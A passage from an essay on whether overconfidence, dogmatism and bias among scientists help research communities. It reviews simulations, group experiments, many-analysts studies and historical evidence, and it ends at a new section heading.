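Dunja Šešelja pointed out in 2019 that most simulations can't distinguish these attitudes, because their agents always work on whatever they believe is best. A simulated scientist who sticks to her belief also sticks to her line of work, and either could cause the benefit. Šešelja concluded that the existing simulations of disagreement supported, at best, persisting with one's methods.

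In one of those simulations, a 2010 model by the philosopher Igor Douven, scientists receive noisy measurements of some quantity. Those who ignored one another got fairly close to the truth quickly, while those who averaged their opinions with their peers' took longer but ended up closer. But every scientist in the model receives the same kind of measurements whatever she believes, so no line of research can be neglected.

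*The Mix Matters*, a later paper by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, uses a bandit model that treats what researchers believe separately from what they work on. It simulates groups of 3 to 12 researchers who share all their results and compare two methods with success rates of 50.1% and 50%. After each round, steadfast researchers ignore one another's opinions. One type of conciliatory researcher adopts the group's average opinion, and another keeps her estimate but becomes less sure of it.

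When each researcher worked on the method she thought better, both types of conciliatory researcher did significantly worse than the steadfast ones. Suppose three researchers all put the worse method at 50%, and put the better one at 52%, 49% and 47%. The first would go on testing the better method, but if the three average their opinions, they all put it at about 49% and nobody tests it again.

Justin and colleagues then changed only how researchers chose their work, giving each one a 1 in 200 chance per round of testing the method she thought worse. With this small amount of exploration, conciliatory groups did as well as steadfast ones. Over the whole simulation, a group of ten does about 500 rounds of exploration, or half a million trials. Chance typically moves a success rate by about 0.07 percentage points in that many trials, which is less than the real difference of 0.1 points between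 the methods, so the group has a good chance of noticing its mistake.

Both kinds of group improved when researchers had to wait ten rounds before switching methods, but the steadfast groups were still ahead. With a wait of fifty rounds, conciliatory groups of ten found the better method in 93.1% of runs, compared with 95.7% for steadfast groups.

This is the best evidence so far that a community can get its variety from how people choose their work, without anyone clinging to a belief. But exploring takes unrealistically little time in the model. A chance of 1 in 200 amounts to about one working day a year, and few scientists could learn anything useful about a rival program in a day. In many fields, exploring means spending years on the less likely option.

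The philosopher Carlos Santana modeled researchers who would choose to work on a theory they consider less likely to succeed than another. In his simulation, these strategic agents, which he called mules, have ordinary credences. They divide their credence in each theory by a logarithm of the number of people already working on it, then work on whichever theory scores highest. Suppose twenty researchers are working on agenda A and five on agenda B, and a mule has a credence of 0.10 in A and 0.08 in B. Using the natural logarithm, A scores 0.10/ln 20, or about 0.033, and B scores 0.08/ln 5, or about 0.050. The mule would join B while still believing that A is more likely to succeed. Like the credit-seekers in earlier models, she has to know roughly how crowded each agenda is.

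Santana doubted that science needs even this much deliberate contrariness. In his simulation, researchers learn more from colleagues who share their approach than from everyone else. He meant this to represent ordinary habits, such as reading papers by people one knows and going to conferences in one's own specialty. Those habits already preserve differences of opinion, though they can also split a field into factions. He concluded that means with fewer drawbacks can provide at least part of the disagreement and variety that people credit to stubbornness, and that stubbornness is useful only in researchers who are still willing to change their minds.

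These results count against premise 4, that no arrangement with fewer drawbacks gives the same spread. But they assume that a researcher will work as hard and as well on a theory she doesn't believe as on one she does, which is always true of simulated agents.

### Can people do their best work without belief?

The strongest argument for overconfidence is that, in practice, people don't pursue ideas vigorously unless they believe them. Someone who gives a research agenda a 5% chance of success may not spend their evenings on it for ten years, or look very hard for an answer to the latest objection. The philosopher P. D. Magnus has suggested that scientists who try to stay agnostic might not pursue their programs vigorously enough, and that the scientific community might do better if they fully embraced their assumptions. Šešelja responded that we can find out whether this is true only by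 studying scientists.

Fleisher has replied to a similar worry, that people who merely endorse a theory are spineless. In *A Defense of Endorsement* and the earlier paper, he argues that endorsement can be more resilient than belief, because a believer ought to give up her belief when there is strong evidence against it, whereas an endorser is allowed to carry on. But the endorser may still find it hard to motivate herself.

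*Six Roles for Inclination* describes a state that might give her some help. A person works out an answer, learns that most experts reject it, and concludes that the experts are probably right. But the answer still seems right to her, and she can't see what is wrong with her reasoning. Such a person has an accurate credence and a nagging reason to keep looking.

Psychologists have tested part of the reply by comparing sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, people whom a group appoints to argue against its view. Charlan Nemeth describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed how much compensation an injured person should get. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could control every message. Each participant favored a low sum and saw that two others agreed. In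 some groups, the third argued for a high sum. Participants learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting what they already believed.

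The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if she believed what she was saying. Groups discussed a management problem with a dissenter who secretly worked for the experimenters and typed from a script. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate held the view she had been told to defend. She still had no significant effect on the number or quality of solutions that participants proposed afterwards. Only a dissenter who had not been assigned the role of devil's advocate led participants to propose more solutions, and more creative ones.

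Studies by other researchers mostly also find that real disagreement works better, but their results are more favorable to devil's advocates. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were better at avoiding a one-sided search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing investment. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't.

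So sincerity does seem to matter, but these experiments support overconfidence less than they might appear to. The sincere dissenter in Nemeth's second study was an actor, so the participants benefited from thinking that she meant what she said, whatever she actually believed. The devil's advocate who was known to hold the view she argued had no such effect, which suggests that appointing the dissenter removes the benefit. This is a problem for any scheme that assigns people to unpopular positions, including the rota that Wei Dai's commenters proposed, but less of a problem for Ellie, who chose her hypothesis herself.

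A dissenter can also be sincere without being overconfident. A researcher who gives C a 5% chance of working can honestly argue, as persistently as she likes, that ten people should work on C when nobody does, as long as she doesn't tell her colleagues that it will probably work.

The experiments can't show whether believers produce better work. Nemeth gave every dissenter the same words, so believers had no chance to find better arguments than devil's advocates would. The discussions were also short, so nobody had to persist through years of bad results.

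## Individual vices that serve the group

If scientists do work harder on programs they overrate, a community may benefit from a fault in its members. Philosophers have defended this idea for overconfidence, dogmatism and bias, and some have tried to prove a version of it.

### The independence thesis

*The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) combines two claims under that name, that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. If both are true, we can't infer how a scientific community should behave just from how a good scientist would behave alone, or vice versa. The first claim is illustrated by Wei Dai's example, in which a hundred rational agents all need a check that none of them finds individually worthwhile, but the argument for overconfidence depends on the second.

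To prove a version of it, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues modeled a connected network of researchers who face a bandit problem and see their neighbors' results. A method passes the individual test if a researcher working alone with it chooses the best option with a probability that approaches one over time, whatever the world is like. A set of methods passes the group test if the same is true of every researcher in the network when they all use methods from the set and each method has at least one user.

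One of their theorems is about researchers who each have a favorite option. In round *n*, such a researcher tries her favorite with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise uses whatever has worked best so far. She fails the individual test because, if her favorite succeeds the first time, it becomes the best option she has seen, so she never tries anything else and can't learn that another option is better. But the group passes if every option is somebody's favorite, because the best option then has a supporter who keeps returning to it. Her neighbors see how well it does and start using it, and their neighbors learn from them. The theorem holds for any problem in which no finite amount of evidence settles the answer with certainty.

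The supporter doesn't return often, making an average of about seven deliberate trials in the first 1,000 rounds and ten in the first 10,000. The average total grows without limit, so the group succeeds eventually, but the theorem doesn't give an estimate of how long that takes.

These researchers are irrational only in the sense that they would do poorly alone, and scientists don't work alone. Someone who knows that her colleagues are testing the other options has less reason to test them herself. She also doesn't need false beliefs, because Mayo-Wilson and colleagues deliberately modeled researchers' actions and left out their beliefs. The theorem therefore supports a mild kind of tenacity more than overconfidence.

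Another of their theorems limits the claim that individual vices can serve the group. Some methods find the best option whatever methods the other people in the network use. If everyone in a group uses such a method, the group always succeeds too, so it doesn't need its members to have vices.

David Hull saw rationality as a property of scientific groups, and in 1988 he said the same of objectivity. On his view, a scientist doesn't have to be impartial, as long as rivals with different prejudices are eager to expose her mistakes.

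### Mandevillian intelligence

In *Mandevillian Intelligence*, Smart named this kind of group success after Bernard Mandeville, whose 1705 poem *The Grumbling Hive* described a thriving beehive full of selfish bees. A case counts as Mandevillian only if the group succeeds, the trait helps cause the success, and the trait is a fault in the individual. Smart's examples include forgetfulness, dogmatism and bias. He claims only that such faults occasionally help.

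A dogmatist can help her research community even if she is wrong and her program fails. Smart suggests that a dogmatist's persistence forces the majority to improve its arguments, and that timid people find it easier to dissent when somebody else already has.

Smart takes a historical example from the philosopher Miriam Solomon. She argued in 1992 that bias did much to spread geologists across different lines of research during the plate tectonics revolution, when they came to accept that continents move. People give too much weight to evidence that is striking or easy to recall, and geologists who have studied different rocks will recall different evidence. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), Solomon developed this into a general standard that when several theories have each had some success but none has had all of it, a community should give each a fair share of its effort, which biased scientists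 can do without intending to.

Peters (2021), in *Illegitimate Values, Confirmation Bias, and Mandevillian Cognition in Science*, points out that a suitable system of rewards might have spread the geologists just as well. This is the difficulty for premise 4, but Peters thinks confirmation bias can overcome it because bias affects how thoroughly scientists work as well as what they work on.

### One-sided reasoning in a debate

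Peters draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and judge their arguments. A person who wants to persuade somebody has little use for arguments against her own view. She can also save effort by letting her opponents look for objections and answering only the ones they raise. So if Mercier and Sperber are right, we should expect people to show confirmation bias.

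We should also expect people to criticize other people's arguments better than their own. In an experiment that Peters describes, participants wrote arguments about reasoning problems and then assessed arguments by others. The experimenters presented some of the participants' own arguments as someone else's, and about half the participants didn't notice. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when it was invalid.

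To apply this to science, Peters imagines five scientists who have four weeks to choose the best of five explanations of how life began. If each scientist examines all five impartially, Peters expects the work to be shallow. Nobody would care enough about any one explanation to search hard for support, and when the scientists found contrary evidence, they might drop an explanation when they should have questioned an auxiliary assumption. If each scientist is instead biased toward a different explanation, every explanation has one committed advocate and four keen critics.

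Both groups divide twenty weeks of work equally among five explanations, so each explanation gets four weeks. But in the impartial group, each of the five scientists spends less than a week on each explanation, and they probably repeat one another's first steps. They could avoid that without bias if each took one explanation for the whole four weeks and then criticized the others. The example supports bias only if a biased scientist does better work in those four weeks than an impartial one would.

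Peters gives a reason to think she might. Other ways of dividing the work would probably rely on money or praise, and psychologists have found that such rewards can weaken people's interest in a task for its own sake. A biased scientist already wants to defend her view. But scientists can divide the work for other reasons. Ellie, the entomologist in Fleisher's example, took up her hypothesis because hardly anyone else was working on it.

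Peters's defense of bias also has conditions. The scientists must hold different views, criticize one another and have roughly equal power and resources. Most must eventually be willing to change their minds, although a few can remain dogmatic. Peters accepts that bias does harm when, for instance, a drug company can pay for favorable studies and suppress the rest.

### Is it really a vice?

If a trait makes science go better, perhaps we were wrong to call it a vice. Smart partly agrees, since in his view dogmatism can be a vice when we assess one person's reliability and a virtue when we assess her community's.

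This objection works well against calling tenacity a vice, but less well against calling overconfidence one. A common way to score a credence is to square its distance from the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If a scientist gives a research program a 60% chance of success when its real chance is 10%, her expected error is 0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × 0.6², or 0.34. If she gave it 10%, her expected error would be 0.09. Her overconfidence makes her belief less accurate, however much her work helps her colleagues.

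Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, raise the more serious doubt that people who seem overconfident may not have made a mistake. They accept that irrational people could form a successful group, but they are skeptical of explaining a real group's success that way. They write that it would be "quite a coincidence" if people's errors systematically helped everyone else, and they recommend looking first for a reason people might have for doing what helps the group.

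They illustrate this with an experiment on information cascades, in which people ignore what they privately know and copy those who went before them. An experimenter secretly chooses one of two urns. One contains two-thirds white balls and one-third black, and the other contains the reverse. Players take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. They earn money for being right. Suppose the first two players announce the mostly white urn and the third draws a black ball. Assuming the first two drew white, the mostly white urn is still twice as likely as the other, so she should announce it too. Everyone after her should do the same whatever they draw, so the group stops learning from new draws.

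Real players often follow their own draw even when the total evidence points the other way. In one experiment, they did so 26% of the time. In another, professional traders who could have started a cascade declined to 51% of the time, compared with 39% for students, and the two groups earned similar amounts.

These players may look overconfident about their own information, which is how *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* explains similar behavior. Rich and Liu suggest that the players may be cooperating instead. In their simulation of ten players, a third player who always announces her own draw lowers her chance of being right from 74% to 67%, but each of the last six players gains two or three percentage points, or 14 points in total. If the players changed places at random every round and whoever came third always announced her own draw, each player would gain about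 0.7 points on average.

Each player would do even better if everyone else made the sacrifice and they didn't. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating can be rational for people who will meet again or have a reputation to protect. So a player could announce the mostly black urn while correctly believing that the other urn is more likely.

Rich and Liu show that this explanation is possible, but not that the players actually reasoned this way. They call their discussion of how cooperation might arise programmatic, and some of the mechanisms they consider need a stable group whose members can tell who has cooperated. There is also separate evidence that people make real errors of confidence, such as overprecision, which is hard to explain as a way of helping others.

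### Could the benefit be an accident?

If some scientists are overconfident and their community gains from it, the gain might still be luck, which would be a poor reason to cultivate the trait. Mercier and Sperber could reply that confirmation bias, at least, is not accidental, because it comes with a talent for criticizing others. Even if they are right, a trait that evolved for persuading people may not suit a research field where an advocate has few critics or her critics depend on her for funding.

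A better reply is that it doesn't matter how a benefit arose if we know when to expect it again. Courts use partisan lawyers without asking why people are partisan. Similarly, a field that meets Peters's conditions is likely to gain from one-sided advocates, which is a reason not to drive them out.

A field has less reason to create more overconfident researchers than to tolerate those it already has. In Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, moderate bias helped, but a stricter form could divide a community permanently. Nobody knows how to tell which of these cases a real field is closer to.

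### Would the norm defeat itself?

Suppose a field openly encourages its members to triple their credence in their own programs. A scientist who finds that she gives hers 30% can remember the norm, divide by three to get back to 10%, and join the favorite program. Funders can make the same correction, but then a candid scientist who reports 10% seems to mean about 3%, so she has to exaggerate too. As a result, scientists report higher credences but work on the same programs as they would have without the norm.

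A field could avoid this by hiring people who are already overconfident, without telling them why. People are also good at exempting themselves. A scientist may agree that most programs fail and that most of her colleagues exaggerate, and still think her own program is different.

If everyone except the scientist discounts her confidence, the community gets her work without being misled by her forecasts. That might be best for the community, but it would be hard to sustain. Peters's conditions include open criticism, from which she would learn what her colleagues think of her chances. Hiding their opinion from her would also be unfair, since she is the one who may lose ten years of her career.

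### Helping, tolerating and encouraging

A defender of overconfidence may mean only that it sometimes helps. One good case would establish that, even if overconfidence did harm nearly everywhere else. Solomon's geologists may be such a case, although she wrote about bias in general.

Whether a community should tolerate overconfidence is a separate question, which depends on what the community would lose by trying to get rid of it. Peters argues similarly about confirmation bias, saying that removing it from science, as some philosophers want to do, might also remove the thorough work it motivates. Tolerating overconfidence can be sensible even if the field would have been better off without it in the first place.

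Anyone arguing that a community should encourage overconfidence would have to show that more of it would help, and would help more than other ways of getting the same work done. Smart considers designing technology that exploits, strengthens or even creates a vice, but admits that the idea seems odd and ethically questionable.

The earlier example of ten researchers and two approaches shows how different tolerating overconfidence can be from encouraging it. Four researchers who wrongly preferred approach B raised the community's chance of an answer from 60% to 87%. A director who found those four already working on B should leave them alone. If she persuaded two more people to overrate B, the chance would fall to 86%, and if she persuaded everyone, it would fall to 30%. A director who knew enough to stop at four could instead ask four people to work on B without misleading them, though they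 might not work as hard as people who believed in it.

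## Commitment in practice: studies of scientists and of problem-solving groups

Scientists often say that they couldn't do good work on a theory without being committed to it. Researchers have interviewed such scientists, tested how they judge evidence and tracked what they choose to work on. They have found plenty of commitment but have done little to measure whether it helps a field discover more.

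### The Apollo scientists

Ian Mitroff, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, wanted to know whether scientists would give up their favorite theories about the Moon once the Apollo missions brought back rocks. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) describes his sample as 42 of the most prestigious scientists who studied the rocks. He interviewed each scientist four times, mostly between missions (*On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*). When he asked which colleagues were most committed to their pet theories and least likely to change their minds, three names came up repeatedly.

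The interviewees rated those three, two other colleagues and themselves on ten scales, such as "biased" to "impartial". They saw the three as biased, rigid and aggressive, but also as the most creative. They noticed almost no change in the three scientists' positions over three years, despite the new data. Mitroff concluded that removing commitment, and even bias, might remove one of the strongest forces that keep science going.

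Mitroff's study can't establish that much, because the ratings record what colleagues thought of the three scientists, not how those scientists revised their credences. Mitroff also chose people who were already eminent. A scientist whose stubbornness had ruined her career would probably not have been studying Moon rocks, so the sample would make stubbornness look more useful than it is.

The interviews also show how hard it is to recognize overconfidence from the outside. One scientist told Mitroff that "the statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in", because nobody listens to neutral ones. Another said people have to overcommit themselves to be heard. Such deliberate overstatement is closer to Fleisher's endorsement than to overconfidence, and anyone who judged these scientists by their papers would have overestimated how sure they were. But a third interviewee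 admitted that scientists subconsciously give less priority to data that count against their views, which sounds more like bias.

### Rating studies that agree with one's views

Several experiments have tested for that bias by changing a study's results while keeping its methods the same. In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler published one about extrasensory perception (ESP). The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) recounts that he wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% replied, and 131 skeptics, of whom 30% replied. Each respondent evaluated an invented telepathy experiment. Koehler varied the quality of its design and whether it found evidence of ESP. Both groups gave better ratings to experiments that supported their own views. The skeptics did so somewhat more, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

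Gabriel and O'Connor cite both this experiment and a 2010 one by Andreas Hergovich and colleagues. In the 2010 experiment, 711 psychologists read a short abstract about predicting 40 kinds of behavior, such as alcohol consumption. The predictions came from either personality traits or astrology, the methods were of low, medium or high quality, and the predictions either worked or failed. The psychologists rated astrology studies more highly when the predictions failed.

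Journal reviewers seem to behave the same way. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 of them to referee manuscripts that described the same procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical perspective. Scientific training may not reduce this kind of bias much. In a conference poster, Doebel and Hassani (2023) reported that prior beliefs influenced psychological scientists' evaluations of invented findings more than they influenced undergraduates'.

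Even a perfectly calibrated reader would show some of the pattern in these results, so they may not be due to confirmation bias alone. Suppose a skeptic gives ESP a credence of 5% and thinks that half of all such experiments are sound. A sound experiment gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one gets it half the time. If the experiment finds no ESP, Bayes's rule raises the skeptic's credence that it was sound from 50% to 63%. If it finds ESP, that credence falls to 22%. A surprising result is a reason to suspect the methods, and Koehler suggested that a Bayesian might be able to defend the ratings he found.

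However, the same skeptic should also raise his credence in ESP after the positive result, from 5% to about 11%. If it stays at 5%, he is being stubborn. Experiments in which people only rate a study's quality can't detect this stubbornness, because they don't measure whether beliefs change.

McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, asked 1,096 psychologists how strongly they believed in various psychological effects and measured how those beliefs changed when other researchers tried to replicate the original experiments. The psychologists moved in the right direction, but not far enough, which fits overprecision. But the journal article based on this work compared them with a Bayesian who trusted the replications completely, and some of them may have had good reasons to doubt the replications. The article also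 found no evidence that psychologists with a personal investment in an effect changed their minds less than others. If that is right, psychologists were slow to update in general, and did not show the special loyalty to their own programs that the argument for overconfidence needs.

### Giving many teams the same data

Prior views might also affect how scientists produce results. In "many-analysts" projects, organizers give the same data and question to many teams and compare their answers. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences in their results.

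Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke gave 73 teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programs. The answers ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive effects, and the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs couldn't explain the differences.

One of those organizers later came to a different conclusion. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams, whose members had said beforehand whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. The two groups' average estimates were close, but the gap grew after adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines and other characteristics. Five decisions in setting up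 the analysis, such as whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants in a country or as arrivals per year, accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted gap.

They argued that the original study did not detect this because it held the teams' methods constant. If ideology affects results through the methods people choose, comparing only teams that used the same methods hides its influence.

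Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon disputed the finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They reported that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted Borjas and Breznau's hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, all close to the original. Breznau and Borjas (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that nothing in their conclusions needed correcting. They also suggested that their critics might be biased too, because the critics had checked more than ten studies and had never found one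 robust.

The effect is weak evidence of bias because it depends on how one treats 6% of the estimates. The result isn't good evidence of impartiality either, because only nine teams were anti-immigration, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

Even if the effect is real, it concerns what researchers wanted to be true or thought good policy, which may differ from what they expected to find. Borjas and Breznau got much the same result after adjusting for each team's prior belief in the hypothesis, which is a reason not to treat ideology in this study as a measure of overconfidence.

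The study also offers some evidence on Peters's claim that biased scientists work more thoroughly. Other participants graded each team's planned analysis without knowing who had written it or what it found. On a standardized scale, moderate teams averaged 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. Borjas and Breznau point out that graders may have preferred conventional methods, and that an unconventional method could be better. Still, the grades provide no evidence that the committed teams did better work.

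Nobody assigned these researchers their politics at random, so something else about them might explain any difference. Experimenters can randomly assign points of view to AI systems. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), AI agents analyzed the immigration question after being told to adopt a point of view. Of the agents with an anti-immigration persona, 13 out of 18 found a significant negative effect, while 9 out of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found a significant positive one. An attitude can therefore affect an analysis of these data when the analyst is a language model told to hold it, but this result doesn't establish whether the same is true of human scientists.

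A larger project compared people who had a stake in a finding with people who mostly didn't. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, recruited 457 analysts to recheck one claim from each of 100 published studies, using the original data. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of 504 reanalyses, but the average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses. The original researchers may have favored analyses that made their findings look stronger. Journals could also produce this gap by preferring papers with large effects, and Aczel and colleagues note that the reanalysts may have been biased toward smaller effects.

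These projects also show that researchers can differ a great deal without any obvious commitment. The 29 teams in the soccer study used 21 different combinations of control variables. But it is much easier to get variety in how people answer one question over a few weeks than in what they spend ten years working on.

### How often scientists take risks

Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans studied that longer-term choice in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015). They used millions of abstracts from biomedical chemistry to build a network that links two chemicals if researchers have studied them together in a paper. Returning to an existing link is a cautious strategy, while adding a new chemical or connecting chemicals from distant parts of the network is riskier.

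The risky strategies were rare, and the mix of strategies changed little over decades. Innovative papers were more likely to be highly cited, but not by enough to make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. For example, suppose a cautious project has a 90% chance of producing a paper, which would get 10 citations on average, while a risky project has a 50% chance of producing one that would average 15. The expected number of citations is 9 for the cautious project and 7.5 for the risky one.

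This supports the idea that ordinary career incentives produce too little exploration, if exploration is worth more to the field than to the person doing it. Overconfidence may explain why some scientists take the risk anyway. A scientist who thinks her 50% chance is 80% would expect 12 citations and choose the risky project. After studying winners of scientific prizes, Foster and colleagues instead suggested that scientists occasionally gamble on a chance of extraordinary success. Someone who cares more about winning a major prize than about her average number of citations may choose the risky project even if she judges her chances accurately.

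Their data can't separate these explanations, because abstracts don't record what scientists expected. The data also leave out projects that never led to a paper, so Foster and colleagues had to infer the risk of failure.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A committed scientist may explore an idea that others neglect, but a powerful scientist can also make it harder for others to explore their own ideas. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin looked for the second effect in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), whose title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

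Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active and compared the small fields those scientists had worked in with similar fields whose leaders were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. Within about five years, the newcomers had made up for the collaborators' lost output. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

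Direct obstruction doesn't seem to explain most of this, since few of the scientists were editing journals or sitting on major grant committees when they died. Newcomers may have been reluctant to challenge a leader in her own field. They were also less likely to enter fields where the dead scientist's collaborators formed a close group or held influential positions, which suggests that a leader's allies can keep outsiders away after her death.

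This is some of the best evidence on commitment and collective discovery, because a death is usually unrelated to how promising a field has become, and because the study measured a whole field's output. It suggests that stubborn researchers can discourage their colleagues from testing other methods, which the simulations mostly leave out. In Zollman's model, a stubborn researcher affects her colleagues only through the results she shares.

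But Azoulay and colleagues measured eminence, not commitment or overconfidence. A brilliant, open-minded leader might also deter newcomers if they thought she had already taken the best problems. The study shows what can happen when a dominant scientist leaves a field, but it provides little evidence about overconfident scientists on the margins, who have few followers and no established position to defend. The argument in six premises is mainly about these marginal scientists.

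### Experiments on problem-solving groups

Scientific fields are hard to experiment on, so psychologists have run experiments on small groups solving simple puzzles. Gabriel and O'Connor cite two of these experiments as confirmation that groups can do better when information spreads less freely.

In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (2008), Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone asked groups of students to find the number between 0 and 100 with the highest hidden score. After each guess, participants saw their own score and the guesses and scores of their neighbors in a network. When the scores rose smoothly to one peak, dense communication helped because everyone could follow the best guess toward it. When finding the best number required a broader search, groups whose members communicated mostly with near neighbors did better.

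Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found something similar in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016). Participants in groups of six combined ingredients to make a remedy for an imaginary virus. The most powerful remedies combined discoveries from two separate lines of development. Groups tended to follow a single line when all members could see each other's work. Groups split into subgroups that worked partly apart developed different lines that they could later combine, and produced more complex remedies. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, explain both results as a trade-off between spreading good solutions quickly and preserving enough variety to find better ones.

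Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson studied estimates instead of searches. In *The Kind of Group You Want to Belong To* (2015), they compared groups in which everyone shared estimates with groups in which each member saw only some of the others' estimates. The second kind was more accurate. To explain why, they used an equation that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates.

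Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, which is off by 10. The members' average squared error is 1,500, and subtracting the variance of their guesses, 1,400, leaves 100, the squared error of the group's average. After they talk, their guesses become 105, 115 and 125. Their average squared error falls to about 292, so the individual guesses are much more accurate on average. But the variance falls to about 67, and the group's average is now 115, which is off by 15 instead of 10.

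The evidence is mixed. *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Duncan Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. Mason and Watts designed the problem to have the features that were supposed to favor slow communication, yet groups in which information spread quickly did better. This was partly because people's willingness to explore depended on their network, whereas simulated researchers usually follow the same rule in every network. Similarly, the Zollman effect turned out to depend on the details of the problem.

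More importantly for the argument about overconfidence, the experimenters kept participants apart by controlling what they could see. An overconfident scientist sees her rivals' results but discounts them, which may be worse than not seeing them, or better, since she can still change her mind later. None of these experiments varied how confident people were in their own solutions. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which seeing other people's estimates narrowed the range of opinion and made people overconfident, whereas defenders of overconfidence hope it will keep opinions varied.

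### Scientists' forecasts about their own projects

At least one study has compared scientists' forecasts about their own projects with the results. For *Principal Investigators Over-Optimistically Forecast Scientific and Operational Outcomes for Clinical Trials* (2022), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked researchers who had recently registered a medical trial how likely it was to meet its main scientific goal, recruit enough patients and finish on time. About one in six replied, 740 in all.

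They were too optimistic about all three. Their average squared error, where lower is better, was 0.25 for their trials' main goals, the same as if they had always answered 50%, and a much worse 0.52 for finishing on time. Their forecasts were still somewhat informative, because trials that met their main goals had tended to receive higher forecasts than trials that didn't.

Overestimation in one's own research is real, at least among the people who answered this survey, but it may be a result of how people choose projects rather than a reason they choose them. Suppose a researcher considers several possible trials and makes an honest but imprecise estimate of each one's chances. The trial that looks best to her is more likely than the others to be one she has overestimated. Unless she allows for this, she will be too optimistic about the trial she picks, even if her estimates of all the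 trials are right on average.

The argument works only if overconfidence leads scientists to projects that others neglect. No study seems to have measured scientists' overconfidence and tested whether it predicts risky choices. The closest evidence comes from business. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh classed chief executives as overconfident if, for example, they kept stock options long after it would have been prudent to cash them in. Those executives' companies spent more on research and got more patents and citations, though only in innovative industries. But an executive directs other people's research with shareholders' money, and a company's patents don't show whether its whole industry learned more.

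A direct test would ask scientists for their credences before they chose a project, follow both the projects they chose and the ones they turned down, and compare what different fields discovered. Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, recommend a small part of this, asking analysts how plausible they find a hypothesis before they see the data. The rest would be much harder, because a field might take decades to settle which program was right, and researchers would need to compare many fields that differ in how overconfident their members are. We know that scientists are often committed and sometimes overconfident, but without such a test we don't know whether their fields would have discovered less if they had been neither.

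## Stubbornness in the history of science, vindicated and wasted

Without a direct test, people who defend overconfidence in science usually cite history, especially scientists who held out against their whole field and turned out to be right. But a scientist who persisted may not have been overconfident, and most people have forgotten the scientists who persisted and were wrong. In judging any one case, it helps to ask what the evidence supported at the time, whether the scientist was more confident than that evidence justified or only kept working on the idea, whether a calibrated person would have had reason to continue, and who bore the consequences of the error.

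### Did one study kill the bacterial theory of ulcers?

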